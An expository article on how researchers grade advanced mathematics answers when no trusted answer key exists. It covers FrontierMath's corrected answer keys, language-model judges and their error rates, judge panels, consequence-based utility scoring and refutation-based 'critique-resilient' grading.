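# Grading hard problems when no reliable answers or tests exist

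## Why answer keys run out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to several AI systems to compare them. It usually consists of questions, an answer key (the trusted reference answers) and a rule for scoring answers by how well they match the key. This worked well for most of the short history of language models, because the people who wrote the questions could answer them better than the models could. In advanced mathematics, this is often no longer true. Developers now test their systems on problems that nobody has solved, or whose solutions are so long that few people could check them, so researchers have had to look for ways to grade answers without a key.

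Grading takes almost no effort when an answer key exists. One example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI released in November 2024. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may reason and run code until it reaches its text limit. It then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number. A program compares the answer with the stored one and gives one point or none. Nobody reads the reasoning, so a model that reaches the right answer by a faulty argument gets full credit.

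A score of this kind is only as reliable as the answer key behind it. Each question must have exactly one correct answer. Someone competent must have worked that answer out, and preferably a second person has checked it. The grading program must recognise the answer in whatever form the model gives it. FrontierMath has had trouble with all of these requirements, although expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems. In January 2026, Epoch AI's staff found a fault in the grader for one of the hardest problems and a mistake in the statement of another, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June 2026 edition corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Until then, a system that solved every problem correctly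 would have lost marks wherever the key was wrong.

The model must also not have seen the answers beforehand. If a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination, the score partly measures memory. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of FrontierMath private, but OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has access to much of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* offers a rough check on whether that access affects scores. In the hardest tier, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch AI had withheld. In the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

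A grader can check a number or formula by comparing it with a stored answer. This fails for proofs because two correct proofs of the same theorem may share hardly a sentence, so someone or something has to read each one. One option is a model judge, a language model that judges whether an answer is right or how good it is. Another is a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that mechanically checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. A proof assistant cannot process ordinary mathematical prose, so somebody must translate the proof first.

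### From school arithmetic to research problems

Two early mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), date from 2021. By the end of 2024, models scored above 90% on GSM8K and close to full marks on MATH. Researchers moved on to harder contests, such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), in which every answer is a whole number below 1,000. xAI's Grok-3 model scored 93.3% on the 2025 exam almost as soon as it was released. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* pooled 105 problems from three such contests and found only four that no model had yet solved.

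A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) attribute saturation both to better models and to the probable presence of many test sets in training data.

FrontierMath was meant to last longer. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 is research-level. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In July 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini had the best Tier 4 score, 6.3%, according to Wolf's (2025) *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, and most of the leading models scored zero. That autumn GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, in the run described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported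 97.6% for the new model.

The last figure is for the corrected edition, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. That edition has 41 private problems in Tier 4, and a score of 97.6% means the model solved 40 of them. It must therefore have solved nearly all the problems that Epoch AI withholds from OpenAI, which makes contamination a poor explanation for the result.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the classic format as text-only problems that are easy to grade, that an expert can do in several hours, and that experts still do better than machines. It calls this format obsolete and advises benchmark makers to drop at least one of these features. Dropping easy grading means that readers must judge the answers, and problems that experts no longer do better than machines often have no answer key.

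### Four conditions

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines the "post-comprehension regime" as the point at which current benchmarking methods cannot measure any significant improvement in the best language models. It lists four conditions, any one of which is enough. The name is a little misleading, because a field could meet one of these conditions while mathematicians still understood every proof that reached them. The paper's remedy is critique-resilient benchmarking, which accepts an answer if no rival model can demonstrate an error in it.

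*People cannot reliably write hard enough questions.* A useful question has to be too hard for current models, have a definite answer and take a reasonable amount of work to write. A number theorist who now spends weeks writing a problem of Tier 4 standard, with a single integer as its answer, should expect GPT-6 Astra to solve it. Marro and colleagues argue that making a problem longer or more complicated does not solve this, because it often adds ambiguity faster than difficulty.

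*People cannot confirm reference answers.* A model may be able to supply the answer key, but someone still has to confirm that it is right. For example, several models answered 281718171540 to one of FrontierMath's public problems, and they were right about the problem as printed. Epoch AI had misstated the problem, so the answer on file was for a different one, and the error was not corrected until January 2026. To find out which side made the mistake, a reader has to redo the derivation.

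*People cannot assess whole answers.* In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The disproof filled 18 pages, and nine leading mathematicians commented on its correctness and importance in a companion paper (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026). Others needed 1.2 million lines of code to translate the argument into Lean, mostly because it relies on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). No ordinary benchmark could devote that much labour to each answer. Marro and colleagues point out that people can often check one disputed step of a long proof even when nobody can certify the whole.

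*People cannot label difficulty.* A problem may look hard because it needs a new idea, because its statement omits a condition, because the reader lacks some background, or because it has no solution. Telling these apart requires nearly solving the problem. Until the mistake in the Tier 4 problem's statement was corrected, a failure on it looked exactly like a failure on a hard problem. Epoch AI then reran the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

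### Three situations that look alike

A problem without an answer key can still be gradable, and discussions of "unsolved" or "unverifiable" problems tend to group together cases that need quite different graders.

Sometimes nobody knows the answer. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. Before then, a benchmark could have included the question but not a key, and experts or a proof assistant would have had to check a long argument for each submission. It can also be hard to tell whether anybody knows the answer. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student working with his friend Liam Price, posted what they took to be the first Erdős problem solved by a language model on its own.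 Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

In other cases someone knows the answer, but someone must still read each new proof. Olympiad examiners have a solution in hand, yet they mark every script from 0 to 7 because a contestant may have found another route. The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad asked for a proof that one can always share out a ring of cupcakes so that each person gets enough of what he or she likes. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy submitted a geometric argument. Epoch AI's reviewer found that it misapplied a theorem and proved only that a fair division exists if one may cut the cupcakes, whereas the problem requires whole ones. The reviewer had to follow the argument to find the error, because the official solution alone would not have exposed it. First Proof, a test built on research questions, also requires someone to read each proof,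 but at a higher mathematical level.

Some problems have no known answer, but an answer would be easy to check once found. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that no sum of four fifth powers of positive whole numbers is itself a fifth power. Nobody knew whether he was right until 1966, when Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published the counterexample 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which anyone with a calculator can confirm. A grader needs no answer key for a problem like this. Epoch AI has built two benchmarks on this idea. In FrontierMath: Open Problems, a program evaluates the solutions, while FrontierMath Erdős accepts only proofs that Lean can check. Not every counterexample is so easy to check. The OpenAI model's answer to Erdős's distance problem was also a counterexample, but it took 18 pages to show that it worked.

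### What already holds

As of late 2026, mathematics questions that are both hard for the best models and already answered by a person have become scarce. A conventional answer key can exist only for questions that someone has already answered. People can still pose problems that defeat the best models, but they do it mostly by choosing problems they cannot solve themselves. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open questions in FrontierMath Erdős in the official run.

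Difficulty labels are also unreliable. A problem's age is a weak guide to its difficulty, since many Erdős problems stayed open for decades only because few people had tried them, and were then solved with modest effort. Expert opinion is a somewhat better guide. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked the 68 problems as significant and difficult, a choice that Epoch AI calls highly subjective, and Epoch AI has since recorded solutions to 17 of them, by people or machines. A difficulty label that holds for a few months is somewhat useful, but a benchmark needs labels that last longer.

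People can still confirm reference answers to hard problems with help from AI. Expert authors and reviewers let errors through in two out of five FrontierMath problems, and an AI-assisted search found most of them. Epoch AI's staff reviewed what the search had flagged and corrected the benchmark. The claim that people will be unable to confirm such answers even with help is a prediction that goes beyond this evidence.

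Whether whole answers can be checked depends largely on how many there are. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated papers on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and that 14 others had needed repairs. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples. Of the whole set, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and the rest needed human readers or a later translation. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote of "if and when" mathematicians understand the ideas in all 372 papers. Bloom describes a similar backlog from amateurs, who post papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. At this volume, there is already no reliable way to check every answer, though a single result that matters enough can still be checked, as nine mathematicians showed when they examined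 the distance problem.

Lean, a proof assistant, checks each step of a proof in the same way whoever wrote it, so the proof's length and its author's trustworthiness hardly matter. Marro and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic in doubting that proof assistants can close the gap. They argue that if a model writes a formal proof too long for people to inspect, "we are forced to trust the AI system we were trying to evaluate". Their other warning, that the formal statement being proved may not express the problem people had in mind, is better founded. When Leech and colleagues wrote, no one had yet confirmed that the statements in OpenAI's Lean proofs expressed the intended problems.

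## Asking a model to judge without an answer key

The cheapest substitute for an answer key is a model judge, which can read an answer written in ordinary prose. Some judges only mark an answer right or wrong. Others score it, for example from 1 to 10, or pick the better of two answers.

Much of the early work on model judges checked their verdicts against people's preferences. But a judge that can predict which of two travel blog posts people will like may still be poor at noticing that a proof is wrong. To measure how well a judge detects errors, researchers use questions with known answers, hide the answers from the judge, and check its verdicts against them. The evidence about judging without an answer key therefore comes mostly from questions that have one, and researchers must justify applying it to questions whose answers are unknown.

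### Judges that cannot answer the question

For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions, such as how a company should account for a two-year telephone lease, along with worked answers. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people then marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or "not sure", and the researchers set aside the 14% that got no clear verdict.

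Five of the six models also served as judges. In one test, a judge saw a correct and an incorrect response to the same question and had to pick the correct one. It did this with no reference answer, then with an answer it had written itself, then with an expert's answer. Since every judge had also taken the test, the researchers knew which questions it could answer. The table gives the judges' agreement with the experts in Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

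| Judge | Judge's own attempt at the question | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
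| Qwen 2.5 7B | correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o was a decent judge of answers to questions it had itself answered correctly, with or without help. On questions it had got wrong, its agreement with the experts fell to 0.30, but rose to 0.83 when it could see the expert's answer. Phi 4 judged no better than chance on questions it could not answer. Having GPT-4o write out its own solution first improved its judging when that solution was right but worsened it when the solution was wrong, presumably because it then marked other answers against its own mistake.

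A reference answer has to be right, but an expert doesn't have to write it. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges together reached 0.69 with the experts' references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had confirmed were correct. They reached 0.46 with no reference, and did worse still, at 0.21, with references that people had deliberately altered to be wrong. Some references in actual use are also wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent.

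Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested a newer judge than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. A typical question asks for the median over a group of published devices, or for the trend in a material's performance over several years. The researchers computed the correct answers to all 755 questions from a database of 45,441 device records. They then had one open model answer every question six times, each time with a different way of searching the literature or with no search. Only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct.

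Opus gave the right verdict on 99.4% of the answers with the answer key and 84.9% without it. Most of the answers were wrong, so a judge that accepted as many answers as Opus did without the key, but picked them at random, would have been right 66% of the time. Kappa measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy a judge closes. It was (84.9 − 66.0) / (100 − 66.0), or about 0.56, without the key and 0.98 with it. Without the key, Opus rejected 31% of the correct answers and accepted 11% of the wrong ones. Giving it up to eight passages from the literature barely helped, because eight passages cannot establish a median over hundreds of papers.

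A judge can still get the total right while misgrading individual answers. With those passages, Opus marked 20.8% of the answers correct, close to the true 20.4%. But in every 1,000 answers, it rejected about 68 of the 204 correct ones and accepted about 71 of the 796 wrong ones, so the errors nearly cancelled. Checking only its average score would not have revealed them. The errors don't necessarily cancel for each system. Without the passages, Opus accepted 47% of the wrong answers from the system that queried the database, and so credited it with 66.4% accuracy when the true figure was 52.6%. A much smaller judge, Qwen3-14B, gave first place to the system that did no searching, although only 4.2% of that system's answers were correct.

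*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both experiments. On this view, a judge without a reference can rely only on its own ability to solve the question, so judging amounts to solving the question again and comparing answers. Suppose a question has four options, and the judge picks the right one with probability c and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. It accepts any answer that matches its own. If c is 0.9, it accepts 90% of correct answers and about 3% of wrong ones. If c is 0.4, it accepts 40% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If c is 0.25, it accepts 25% of both, so its verdicts don't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

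This is too strict for longer answers, and the paper limits its model to questions with a single answer. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 agreed with the experts more often than chance even on questions the models had got wrong. A worked answer may contradict itself or misapply a theorem, as Grok 4 Heavy's olympiad proof did, and a judge can notice that without having a solution. The solar-cell answers gave a judge little to check, because a wrong median looks just like a right one. A research proof is somewhere in between, since most of what a judge needs to check it is on the page, but following it may take nearly as much skill as finding it.

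### Lenient verdicts, and references that mislead

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that, without a reference answer, they tended to credit incorrect answers. Adding the reference answer to the prompt changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed with human judgments on a sample that people had marked. Kranti and Vajjala recommend calibrating a judge on a sample with reference answers before using it without them. This is sensible, but it works only if the sample resembles the remaining problems, which is hard to ensure when nobody has solved them.

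Scores on a scale have a related weakness. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models, whose ratings of the same response changed from one run to the next and bunched near the top of the scale. Most responses seem strong when a judge reads each one alone. But judges are not always lenient. In the solar-cell test, Opus 5.5 rejected a larger share of the right answers than the share of wrong answers it accepted.

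According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference answer helps a judge when only one answer is acceptable but hurts when it is one of many acceptable answers. In the paper's test of the first case, the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on right and on wrong answers) was 0.919 with the reference and 0.645 with no help at all. On summaries, a reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as wrong, though the increase was small enough to depend on the scoring method. Mathematical proofs, like summaries, can be acceptable in many forms, so a judge that relies too heavily on the official solution will mark down a proof that takes an unfamiliar route.

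### Asking again, and asking several judges

If a model's verdicts vary from run to run, the obvious remedy is to ask many times and average. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) worked out how much this can help when a model scores its own solutions. For a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, p is the chance that the wrong one scores at least as high as the correct one. Since p = p² + p(1 − p), the error splits into a squared bias, p², and a variance, p(1 − p). The variance is zero when the judge always puts the pair in the same order, even if that order is wrong.

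Suppose a judge misorders each of nine pairs of solutions 40% of the time and a tenth pair 90% of the time, for an average error of 45%. If a majority vote over very many runs decides each pair, the nine come out right and the tenth comes out wrong. The error drops to 10%, and further runs will not reduce it because all of it is bias.

Buvanesh and colleagues observed this pattern in mathematics, programming and puzzles. They had two fairly small models write 128 solutions per problem and then choose the best. As the models used more computing to choose, accuracy levelled off, on average, 14.3 percentage points below the share of problems with at least one correct solution. They estimate that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error that remained as computing grew. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, levelled off 9 points below the equivalent share when it had eight attempts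 at each of a set of command-line tasks. Showing the judge random groups of four solutions raised accuracy by up to 7 points over the best rival method but left the bias in place. In a preliminary experiment, having a different model do the scoring was more effective against the bias.

The argument for a panel of judges depends on the judges making different mistakes. Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of answers and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges are (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%) or when all three are (0.2³ = 0.8%), which comes to 10.4%. If the three always err on the same answers, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and paying for the two extra judges gains nothing. If each judge is still wrong 20% of the time, but 10% of the answers fool all three and their other errors are independent, the majority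 is wrong about 13% of the time. Adding more judges who are fooled by the same answers cannot bring this below 10%.

Majority voting increases the error rate when each judge is wrong more often than right. Qwen3-14B, judging without help, accepted 68% of the wrong answers that the non-searching system gave in the solar-cell test. A majority vote of three independent judges with that error rate would accept 76% of them. Requiring all three to accept an answer would cut this to 31%, but it would also reject many correct answers.

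Real judges share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares three language models with a "decision model", a cheaper and faster kind of grader. On answers to health questions, the decision model made 92 errors, and the language models gave the same wrong verdict in 55.8% of those cases, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. The middle verdict of the three language models never beat the best single judge, and on one set of essays it trailed by 12.8 points. The researchers picked the best judge using the same data, which slightly inflates its score, but a panel like this is clearly much less useful than the calculation for independent judges suggests.

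Judges also favour their own work. The judges in *No Free Labels* were on average more likely to accept a wrong response if they had written it, so a leaderboard where models grade one another has to prevent each model from grading itself. Benchmarks of unsolved problems still rely on several judges. OpenProblemBench uses four, and UQ runs answers through a series of model validators before people see them. Some rating models give more weight to judges that appear more reliable.

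### Testing whether a solution helps

An indirect method asks for no verdict. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, call it Consequence-Based Utility. It starts with a question that nobody can grade, several candidate solutions, and one or two related questions whose answers are known. A model, the solver, reads the original question together with one candidate solution. It then tries a related question, and a program checks its answer against the key. After many attempts, the candidate's score is simply

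U = correct answers / (related questions × attempts per question).

The solver does the same with every other candidate, and the candidate that helped it most ranks first. The assumption is that a correct solution contains a method that carries over to similar problems, while a wrong one tends to mislead the solver or teach it nothing. Mathematicians have long judged hypotheses partly by what follows from them, and many results in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis. Son and colleagues compare an ordinary judge to a programmer who reads code, and their own method to running the code on test cases.

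To test this, they paid academics about $600 per question for 70 research-level questions, each with an expert's solution and up to two related questions. Each question also came with nine model-written solutions, four correct and five wrong, so a random pick would be correct about 44% of the time. Four open models served both as ordinary judges and as solvers, with 64 runs in each role to keep the compute comparable.

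When GPT-OSS-120B acted as a judge, its top-ranked solution was correct 67% of the time, compared with 76% when it acted as a solver. The other three models did 2 to 14 points better as solvers. The gap was widest for the experts' solutions, which are often terse. GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one for only 49% of questions as a judge, but for 83% as a solver. Judges seem to favor full solutions with a conventional layout, but these qualities do little to help a solver that needs a method. Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that the model had rated above average as a judge and below average as a solver. About seven in ten skipped steps that a reader would need, about as many contained an outright error, and three in ten used a named result without deriving it or stating its conditions.

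The advantage of utility scores depends on difficulty. As questions got harder for the model, an ordinary judge's scores for correct and wrong solutions moved closer together, while utility scores continued to separate them much better. The judge's scores still differed somewhat even on questions the model practically never solved, which is further evidence that judging isn't just solving the question again. On easier contest problems, ordinary judging did better. GPT-OSS-20B's top choice was correct 94% of the time when it judged solutions directly and 86% of the time when it used utility scores, because a solver that can already answer the related question will succeed whatever solution it has read.

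One published example suggests how a wrong solution could still help. The problem is to find a certain sum attached to a symmetry group called D8. The expert shows that the sum equals the number of the group's "left cells", which is 11,504. A wrong candidate solution makes the same reduction, but then confuses left cells with a different set of objects and gives 170. A related question is to find the same sum for another group, E7. A solver that knows how to count left cells could use the reduction, ignore the error and get the related question right, in which case the wrong solution would score as well as the expert's.

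The judge can also recognize correct solutions that the utility score misses. With Qwen3-235B as the solver, only 52% of the correct model-written solutions had a utility score above the average for their question, but when the same model acted as a judge, it rated 90% of them above average. The utility score measures whether another model can learn something from a solution, and a correct argument may be too compressed for that. The two methods make different mistakes, so they work well together. A simple classifier predicted correctness with 67% accuracy using Qwen3-235B's verdicts, 73% using its utility scores, and 80% using both.

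The method still needs an answer key for a set of related questions. These must be hard enough that the solver sometimes fails but not so hard that it always does, so a stronger solver needs harder questions. Models can write the questions, and in two such trials GPT-OSS-20B improved from 43% to 79% and from 45% to 72%. These figures are weaker evidence than the rest because models also decided which solutions counted as correct. Son and colleagues leave open problems to future work. An open problem in a well-explored area may have related problems that are already solved, but one that needs a new idea may have no related solved problems that the idea helps with.

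### Scoring answers against other answers

Another family of methods uses only the answers. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposed GEM, which is based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing helps you predict another. For example, someone who has read a book carefully can predict more of another careful reader's report on it than someone who has seen only the cover. GEM takes two answers to the same task from different sources and assumes neither to be correct. A language model estimates how probable the second answer is, before and after reading the first. The score is log P(second | first) − log P(second). If the estimate rises from one in a thousand to one in ten, the first answer has supplied log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information about the second.

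This works if the two answers share only what their writers learned from the task. A shared style or an obvious summary can also make one text predict another, so a variant of GEM first shows the language model a synopsis and counts only what the answer adds to it. Shared mistakes are harder to remove. If two models both confuse left cells with the same other objects and both answer 170, each answer predicts the other very well. GEM was built for judgments such as reviews of academic papers, and its scores are most informative when averaged over many tasks. They are weak evidence that any particular proof is right or wrong.

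In peer ranking, the models that answer the questions also grade one another's anonymous answers. A program combines the grades into a ranking, gives higher-ranked models more weight as graders, and repeats until the ranking settles. *PiCO* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach and assumes that models that answer better also grade better. *No Free Labels* partly supports this assumption, since it found that a judge did best on questions it could answer. Peer ranking can fail when most of the models share an error. If three of five models accept the same false lemma, they approve one another's proofs, rise in the ranking, and gain more weight when they mark down the two that were right.

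### Choosing between research proposals

Many judgments outside mathematics have no provable answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. This ability would matter a great deal if AI systems did such research on their own. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

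The benchmark uses one researcher's preference for each pair of proposals in place of an answer key. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if that researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. The scores of researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with this preference 77% of the time, which serves as the estimate of human accuracy.

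This selection was needed because the researchers' first impressions agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Keeping only strongly confident judgments made after discussion raised agreement to 68%, and requiring the two-point gap raised it further. Some disputes were easy to settle, such as the 17% of cases where one researcher had misread the proposal. Disputes were harder to settle when the researchers expected different things of a technique or of future AI systems (23%), or gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty (21%).

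The models did poorly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between roughly 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance. Its accuracy rose from 48% when it reasoned briefly to 60% at maximum effort. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its prompt, although they were instructed not to. On the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a prompt, removing the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points.

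A low score here shows disagreement with experienced researchers, but not necessarily bad judgment. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, and a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them. But better judgment cannot explain the order effects, which were strongest in the models that scored worst.

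## Counting an answer as correct until it is refuted

A judge that cannot solve a problem may still be able to confirm that a particular line of a solution is wrong. Suppose an answer relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive whole number n. The claim holds for every n up to 39, so a reader who tries a few values will probably believe it. For n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone can confirm this with a calculator, without understanding the rest of the answer. Grading by refutation counts an answer as correct until someone produces evidence of this kind.

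### The definitions

Marro and colleagues call such evidence a witness, which they define as an object that certifies an error and that someone can verify using only a local excerpt of the answer. Examples include a counterexample to a lemma, a failing test case for a program, a wrong line of algebra, and a pair of contradictory statements. A field is witness-admitting if its incorrect answers have witnesses, even if nobody can find them.

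A critic is a model that looks for errors. Its critique consists of a claim and a witness that is sufficient for someone to evaluate the claim. The person or model that does the evaluating is the adjudicator. Marro and colleagues describe the adjudicator as a bounded verifier, because it has a fixed budget of effort, B, and one narrow task. Given a question q, an answer a and a witness w, it returns one of three verdicts:

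Check(w; q, a, B) = upheld, rejected or unresolved.

The verifier must be sound, meaning it never upholds an invalid witness. It may still reject a valid witness or run out of budget. A critique is valid if the adjudicator upholds it.

A critic can claim that an answer is incorrect, that it is obscure, or that the question is ill-posed. An answer is obscure if the adjudicator cannot check it within the budget because important steps are missing or unexplained. A question is ill-posed if it is ambiguous, contradictory or underspecified in a way that changes the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an ill-posed programming task. The task asks for a series as long as the number of days in a date range, counting both end dates. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten days, but the task's hidden test requires nine.

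An answer is critique-resilient, relative to a given set of critics, an adjudicator and a budget, if those critics make no valid claim that it is incorrect or obscure. A valid claim that the question is ill-posed removes the question, and neither side gains.

If the adjudicator is sound, an upheld claim of incorrectness shows that the answer contains an error, but survival shows only that these critics, with this budget, failed to establish one. Among the surviving answers in Marro and colleagues' trial, a stronger model judged about 4% of pairs of answers to the same question mutually incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. An upheld claim of obscurity does not show that the answer is wrong. A correct proof loses if it is too terse for the adjudicator to follow, and many of the experts' solutions in Son and colleagues' study might have lost this way.

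### Popper and Lakatos

Karl Popper argued in 1934 that no number of observations can prove a universal law, but a single contrary observation can refute it. He concluded that scientists should test their theories as severely as they can. In his view, surviving these tests shows only that a theory has held up so far, not that it is probably true.

Imre Lakatos carried the idea into mathematics in *Proofs and Refutations*, which first appeared as a series of articles in 1963 and 1964. An imaginary class discusses Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus edges plus faces is always 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has twice as many of each, which gives 4. Some pupils take the hollow cube as a refutation. Others reply that it isn't a proper polyhedron, and the class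 starts to argue about which solids the theorem was meant to cover. People have the same dispute over a benchmark when one side says that the answer is wrong and the other that the question was unclear.

Lakatos also distinguished global counterexamples, which refute the theorem, from local ones, which refute only a step in the proof. The value n = 40 is a local counterexample. It refutes the lemma, but the answer's conclusion may still be true. Critique-resilience counts an error of either kind against the answer, so it is stricter than an answer key that gives full credit for the right number.

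### Errors that have witnesses and errors that don't

The false lemma about primes fits the definition. The witness is one number and one multiplication, and the adjudicator needs to read only the sentence that states the lemma.

A proof with a missing case fits less well. Suppose a proof that the square of any whole number leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4 covers only even numbers. The theorem is true, so it has no counterexample, but a critic can name 3 as a number the proof doesn't cover. To confirm this, the adjudicator has to know that the proof doesn't deal with odd numbers elsewhere, which an excerpt cannot show. Letting the answerer reply mostly solves this, because the answerer can point to the passage if it exists. The critic must also identify the right flaw. Under Marro and colleagues' rules, if a proof omits a case and the critic calls it circular, the adjudicator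 rejects the critique and the faulty proof survives.

False claims that something exists are even harder to refute. Arithmetic refutes an answer that states 6³ + 8³ = 9³, since the left side is 728 and the right side is 729. An answer that states only that *some* two positive cubes add up to a cube is also false, but to refute it, a critic would have to show that every pair fails, which is a case of Fermat's Last Theorem. Marro and colleagues list existence claims without constructive proofs among those that lack witnesses. A critic can still attack a bare assertion as obscure, so the problem is smaller than it seems. It grows when the answerer supports the claim with a long indirect argument, because the critic then has to find the faulty step.

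Sometimes no single step is faulty. A proof might replace a quantity with an approximation a thousand times, each time raising its value by 0.1%. Any one replacement is harmless, but together they multiply the result by 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7. No excerpt contains the error, so by the strict definition the proof has no witness. A critic could still submit a short calculation of the accumulated effect, but that is a claim about the whole proof, and the adjudicator would have to trust that the thousand steps are alike. If the steps differ, checking the claim takes about as long as reading the proof. A term whose meaning shifts between page 3 and page 40 is easier to deal with, because the critic can set the two passages side by side.

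Marro and colleagues acknowledge that only some fields fully satisfy their assumption. Mathematics satisfies it when an answer makes definite, general statements that a counterexample could refute. The assumption holds less reliably as proofs become longer and more indirect, which is also when graders most need an alternative to reading them.

### How much survival is worth

Popper would not have put a number on survival, but a benchmark has to. Let c be the share of answers that are correct before anyone criticises them, and let d be the share of wrong answers that a critic catches. If the critic never faults a right answer, then

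P(correct, given survival) = c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − d)).

If half of 1,000 answers are correct, and a critic refutes 80% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones, then 500 correct and 100 wrong answers survive. A surviving answer is therefore correct with probability 500/600, or 0.83. A second, equally accurate critic whose misses are independent of the first's would refute 80 of the remaining 100 wrong answers, raising the probability to 500/520, or 0.96. If the second critic missed the same wrong answers as the first, the probability would stay at 0.83.

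| Correct before criticism | After one critic | After two independent critics | After two critics with the same blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.996 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
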